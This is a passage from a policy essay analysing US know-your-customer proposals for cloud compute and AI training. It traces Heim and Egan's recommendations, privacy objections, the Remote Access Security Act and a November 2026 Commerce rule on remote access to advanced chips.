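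Heim and colleagues judge that a good provider with a careful customer can keep out most opportunistic attackers, but not state-backed hackers. They want government and industry to develop stronger standards for providers that hold frontier models. The proposed rule would require providers to describe how they or their customers protect model weights, but it sets no standard for that protection.

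Biden's order required American developers to report safety test results and whether they had trained a model mainly on biological sequence data, but included no way to check their answers. To check them, providers would need "confidential computing", in which secure hardware lets a customer prove a particular fact about its work without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues thought this promising but noted that nobody had fully tested it in commercial use. They also found no explicit authority for providers to stop a foreign customer from training a model merely because someone might misuse it later.

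They were also concerned about providers with a stake in their customers' success, citing Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. Such companies have reason to help each other with false reports. The proposed rule covers an American provider that invests in a foreign developer by giving it cloud credits, but relies on that provider to make the report.

### Objections from privacy and from security practice

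The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a group that campaigns for digital rights, argued that the AI reports would force many providers to break the law. The Stored Communications Act protects customer records held by companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, as most cloud providers do. A government agency needs a subpoena, a court order or a warrant to make such a company hand over a subscriber's name, address or means of payment, and a subpoena may not be enough for IP address records. The proposed rule would require providers to send all of this to Commerce routinely. The center found no exception that applied, and argued that the general powers behind the rule cannot override a specific statute. It asked Commerce to drop the reports, limit them to companies outside the act or explain why they were lawful.

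Egan and Heim's use of billing data does not solve this problem. Providers would not need to read customers' files, but the act also protects customers' identities and payment details, which are the core of any KYC report. Egan and Heim's six-monthly regional totals should be easier to defend because they contain no names. For many cases, Heim and colleagues recommend that providers keep the records themselves and release them only under existing legal authority. This should also be easier to defend, but Commerce would learn less, and often later.

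The Center for Democracy & Technology accepted that collecting the records was legal but thought it risky. To prove they are exempt from the rule, Americans might have to show a passport, since foreigners can also get driver's licenses. Providers would probably keep copies in case of an audit. The rule would require providers to keep foreign customers' identity records until two years after the account closed or was last used. The stored documents would attract the hackers the rule is meant to stop and could endanger journalists and dissidents. The rule does require providers to restrict access to the records and protect them with encryption or similar methods. The center wanted providers to destroy proof of American status promptly and to keep less data on foreigners, and for a shorter time.

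Egan and Heim have a better answer here, although it comes from their high threshold rather than from billing data. A dissident with a small website would never come near the threshold of 10^26 operations. Their full scheme would collect more sensitive details than Commerce's, including home addresses and dates of birth, but only from the people who own or run a few very large customers. The lighter checks they suggested for everyone else could raise the same problem again, depending on what providers had to collect.

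Commenters objected in 2021 that capable hackers would get around identity checks, though such hackers may find it harder to disguise an attack. The proposed rule partly allows for this by letting a provider ask for an exemption from the customer identification requirements if it runs an abuse-deterrence program. The program would identify warning signs of malicious activity, watch for them and respond, for example by contacting the customer or suspending the account. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and took part in an industry group for sharing threat data while protecting privacy.

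For ordinary accounts, this seems a better use of effort than collecting telephone numbers. It cannot replace identity checks for large training runs, because the training may look normal and the government cares about who is doing it. The exemption reflects this by not covering the AI reports. An exempt provider would still have to give Commerce the name, address and owners of any foreign customer training a covered model, so it would have to collect these details from its largest AI customers. If Commerce granted such exemptions widely, providers would skip identity checks for most customers and thoroughly investigate the few largest, which is close to Egan and Heim's original idea.

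## Restricting access, enforcing the rule and what followed

Under the proposed rule, a provider would tell Commerce that a foreign customer was training a very large model, and the training would normally continue. Egan and Heim wanted the government to require some customers to get its permission before training.

### Licenses for companies on the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign parties that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy, and exporters need a license to send them controlled goods. Egan and Heim proposed that American providers also need a license to sell compute above the threshold to a listed company. If another customer turned out to be working for a foreign military or intelligence service, the Bureau of Industry and Security could add controls for that case.

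They proposed restricting no one else. Other Chinese companies could keep renting, and the government would use what it learned from the identity checks to decide whether to add restrictions. The obvious way around such a license is to use a company that Commerce has not listed. Good ownership checks would expose a subsidiary of a listed company, but not an independent firm that trains a model and then passes it to the military.

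The proposal also faced a legal obstacle, because the Bureau had issued an opinion in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover cloud computing. It reaffirmed that opinion in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). To license the sale of computing, the Bureau would have had to change its position or get clearer authority from Congress.

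### The argument against a blanket ban

Some members of Congress wanted to go much further. A July 2023 House bill would have prohibited American support for any remote use of controlled chips by actors in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed such a ban, mainly because rented access is easier to control than an exported chip.

Heim and Egan qualified the comparison in their December 2023 comment. They conceded that the government controls a chip's first destination and first buyer, and can punish a buyer it catches in a violation. They also mentioned research on building controls into chips.

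They expected a ban to have drawbacks as well. American cloud and chip companies would lose sales, while Chinese customers would move to less regulated countries or put more effort into domestic technology. Without a ban, those customers would keep depending on American software such as Nvidia's. Washington would keep a source of intelligence on Chinese developers and could threaten to cut them off later.

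Finally, Heim and Egan thought the government could wait. In their view, existing models had not shown risks serious enough to justify strong restrictions, and American companies were likely to build the next generation first. Biden's order required those companies to report the results of their safety tests, so officials would learn of new dangers early and could then restrict customers who were not on the Entity List. Heim and Egan rejected country-wide restrictions on above-threshold compute, but only "at this stage".

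The weakness in this argument is that cutting off a customer's computing does not take back the model. In the earlier example of a 60-day training run, the customer passes 80 percent of the threshold on day 48. If Commerce ordered the provider to cut off access that day, the customer might already have saved the partly trained model elsewhere and would need only the remaining fifth of the computing to finish it. After day 60, a cutoff would be too late to stop the training. The customer could copy the finished model as often as it liked, which makes the model harder to control than an exported chip.

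The power to cut off access is most useful before a training run begins. A license requirement works at that point, but Egan and Heim would have applied it only to listed companies. For everyone else, the government would have to discover a danger in an American model, decide what to do and instruct the providers before a Chinese developer finished training a similar model. Egan and Heim partly addressed this by suggesting that the Bureau could step in if a customer from a country of concern ordered a record amount of compute. But a developer a year behind the Americans would not need a record amount, and its model might still be dangerous.

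Heim and Egan also recognized that Chinese companies could gain from smaller purchases of compute. A company might send many small jobs to American servers to free its own chips for training. Requiring a license for compute above the threshold would not prevent this, which was one reason they wanted Commerce to collect regional totals every six months.

### The rule's special measures

The proposed rule's special measures could have come much closer to a ban, because Commerce could apply them to every account from a foreign jurisdiction. Trump's Executive Order 13984 required the Commerce Secretary to consider whether a measure would put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage or harm legitimate business. Egan and Heim raised much the same concerns about a blanket ban.

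But the grounds for these measures were malicious cyber activities. A Chinese laboratory that rented 48,000 chips and carried out no cyberattacks would give Commerce no clear grounds to use them, even if its model later helped the Chinese military. Commerce would receive a report on the training run but would need another legal power to stop it. An Entity List license would have filled part of this gap, but only for listed companies.

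### Penalties and government capacity

Egan and Heim concluded from the Bank of Boston penalty, and the years of neglect before it, that a reporting duty has little effect unless regulators enforce it. They wanted regulators to coach cloud providers and impose "non-trivial penalties for deliberate non-compliance", and to have the power to order a provider to suspend a customer.

The proposed rule relied on the penalties in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. If Commerce treated the rental contract as the transaction, a provider that failed to report a $350 million training run could in principle owe $700 million.

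Detecting a violation would be harder, because providers understand their own systems far better than officials do. Egan and Heim worried that a new regulator might come to depend on the industry it supervised, and advised it to seek help from AI researchers and from governments more experienced in regulating AI, such as the EU. They also suggested paying whistleblowers, as Congress had done for money laundering in 2022. Such payments seem well suited to large training runs, since many of a provider's engineers and sales staff would know about a cluster of 48,000 chips. They would probably work less well for foreign resellers, whose employees American law may not protect. Egan and Heim thought investigators might also need to search the dark web for undisclosed resale.

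They proposed a new Commerce unit for AI regulation to run the scheme. It would work with the Bureau, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and the defense and state departments. For comparison, they noted that the 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million to FinCEN, including money for 350 staff. A unit that dealt with a few dozen AI developers could be much smaller, but it would need people who understood both training clusters and company ownership, and it would have to compete with cloud companies to hire many of them.

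### What happened to the proposed rule

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This removed the instructions behind both the AI training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers' customers. His own 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce still had a basis for customer identification and the special measures.

The Commerce Department did not finish the rule. In spring 2026, a CNAS visiting fellow wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that both administrations had proposed customer verification but no provider was required to do it. It is unclear whether Commerce has formally withdrawn the proposal or left it pending.

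The revocation also undermined Heim and Egan's case for waiting. They had counted on safety test results, which Biden's order required American developers to report, to show when the government should tighten access. The revocation ended the developers' legal duty to report those results, and because the proposed rule was unfinished, the government never gained the reports on foreign customers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

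Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025, and the House passed it in January 2026. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let the Bureau regulate remote access to controlled items, issue licenses for it and punish violations, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would give the Bureau firm legal authority for the kind of license Egan and Heim had proposed.

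Accounts differ on how strict the bill is. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a prohibition on remote access without a license. The unofficial summary in congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act* describes a power that the Secretary of Commerce may choose to use. If that summary is right, the bill's effect would depend on the administration. After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. A separate Senate bill, S. 3519, is narrower. According to congress.wiki, it would cover only a "foreign person of concern" who uses a cloud service from outside the United States.

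The article in Issues in Science and Technology supports the House bill but argues that the bill needs a KYC scheme to work, because a provider cannot refuse prohibited customers without knowing who its customers are. The article responds to the charge of surveillance by saying that the government would see customers' identities but not the private content of their work. This does not fully answer the Center for Democracy & Technology's legal objection, which concerned the identity and payment records themselves.

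### The remote access rule of November 2026

Before the Senate acted, the executive branch used existing law to restrict remote access. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that US officials were studying in August 2026 how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. The new rule followed on November 16 and took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which means it applies while the public can still comment on it. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

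The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export advanced chips to an overseas data center if the exporter knows that the center will provide a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau will decide applications case by case. By requiring a license for the chips and not the computing service, it could restrict remote access without completely abandoning its 2009 opinion.

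The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data center in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later starts serving a large Chinese developer, its owner or operator must get a license. Data centers that served such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get one, or they "face future export restrictions". In 2023 Heim and Egan had written that no mechanism existed to influence how an exported chip was used. The new rule is meant to create one by threatening the data center's future chip supply, but the government still has to find out that the use has changed.

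The threshold is far lower than Egan and Heim's. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data center provides significant compute when access exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 16,000 units, so about 750 H100s reach the threshold. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. In Egan and Heim's example, a run that reached 10^26 operations in 60 days used 48,000 H100s.

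Because the new threshold measures capacity, an operator can apply it when signing a contract, without estimating how much computing will go into one model. It covers inference as well as training. It also makes a large cluster hard to split, because the rule adds together data centers linked to work as a unified whole. A developer that wanted 48,000 H100s in lots of no more than 750 would need at least 64 separate centers, which would lack the fast connections that training requires.

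The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social media service shows its users. This exemption brings back the problem of working out what customers are doing. ByteDance, for example, runs social media services and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, has trained its most advanced models mainly in Southeast Asia. A data center that rents chips to such a company may have to establish which chips are used to recommend videos and which are used to train a frontier model.

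The rule requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence", including checking whether companies or people in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer. This is a form of KYC, but it is meant to determine whether a transaction needs a license, whereas the 2024 proposal concerned foreign customers from every country.

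The two rules also cover different places. The November rule concerns chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries, so it does not seem to apply when an American provider rents out chips that it bought and runs in the United States. The 2024 proposal could most easily reach data centers in the United States, where providers still have no general duty to identify Chinese customers. Abroad, the November rule can cover local operators and foreign subsidiaries that the proposal left out.

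It adds a separate license requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are made. The Bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. This is harsher than the diplomacy Egan and Heim preferred, although they too saw threatening to withhold chips as a last resort.

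The rule's origin raises doubts about who will have the expertise to enforce it. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. "Super intelligence" is the government's new official term for AI. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Egan and Heim had wanted Commerce to develop its own expertise by designing the scheme and then running it. The Bureau may have that expertise and simply have lost an argument within the administration, but it must now judge license applications under a rule that others wrote.

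### Egan's later position

Egan appears to have become more willing to restrict Chinese customers as a group. In December 2023 she and Heim supported a license requirement only for listed companies. In July 2025, in *Global Compute and National Security*, she praised the cloud provisions of the AI diffusion framework, which applied to Chinese actors in general. The Trump administration had announced in May that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

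The change is smaller than it may seem. Heim and Egan had always said the government could extend restrictions beyond the Entity List once the risks became significant, and the framework's restriction concerned frontier training, their main interest from the start. Egan's approval of this part of the framework does not commit her to a ban on small Chinese customers or to a threshold of about 750 chips.

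Two later CNAS pieces are not good evidence of Egan's views. The spring 2026 article identifies its author only as a visiting fellow, but Egan is a senior fellow. *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*, the center's analysis of the November rule, is by Michelle Nie Duncan, whom CNAS credits on its page for the Issues in Science and Technology article. Egan does not seem to have published an assessment of the rule under her own name.

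The Carnegie Endowment's May 2026 analysis gives some reason to revise the 2023 argument. Egan and Heim feared that a ban would drive Chinese customers to other countries. If Carnegie is right, the leading Chinese developers went to Southeast Asia without a ban, partly to avoid American intelligence agencies. This supports Egan and Heim's belief that hosting these customers would give Washington valuable information. It also suggests that the customers most worth watching would avoid American data centers for that reason. If so, the United States would lose less business and intelligence by banning Chinese customers from those data centers than Egan and Heim feared, but the ban would also do less to slow Chinese AI development.

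In Southeast Asia, a local operator often holds the billing records and the power to cut off a customer. An American KYC rule could not easily reach that operator, but controls on its future chip shipments might. Singapore alone provided 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2023, which Heim and Egan called surprising at the time.
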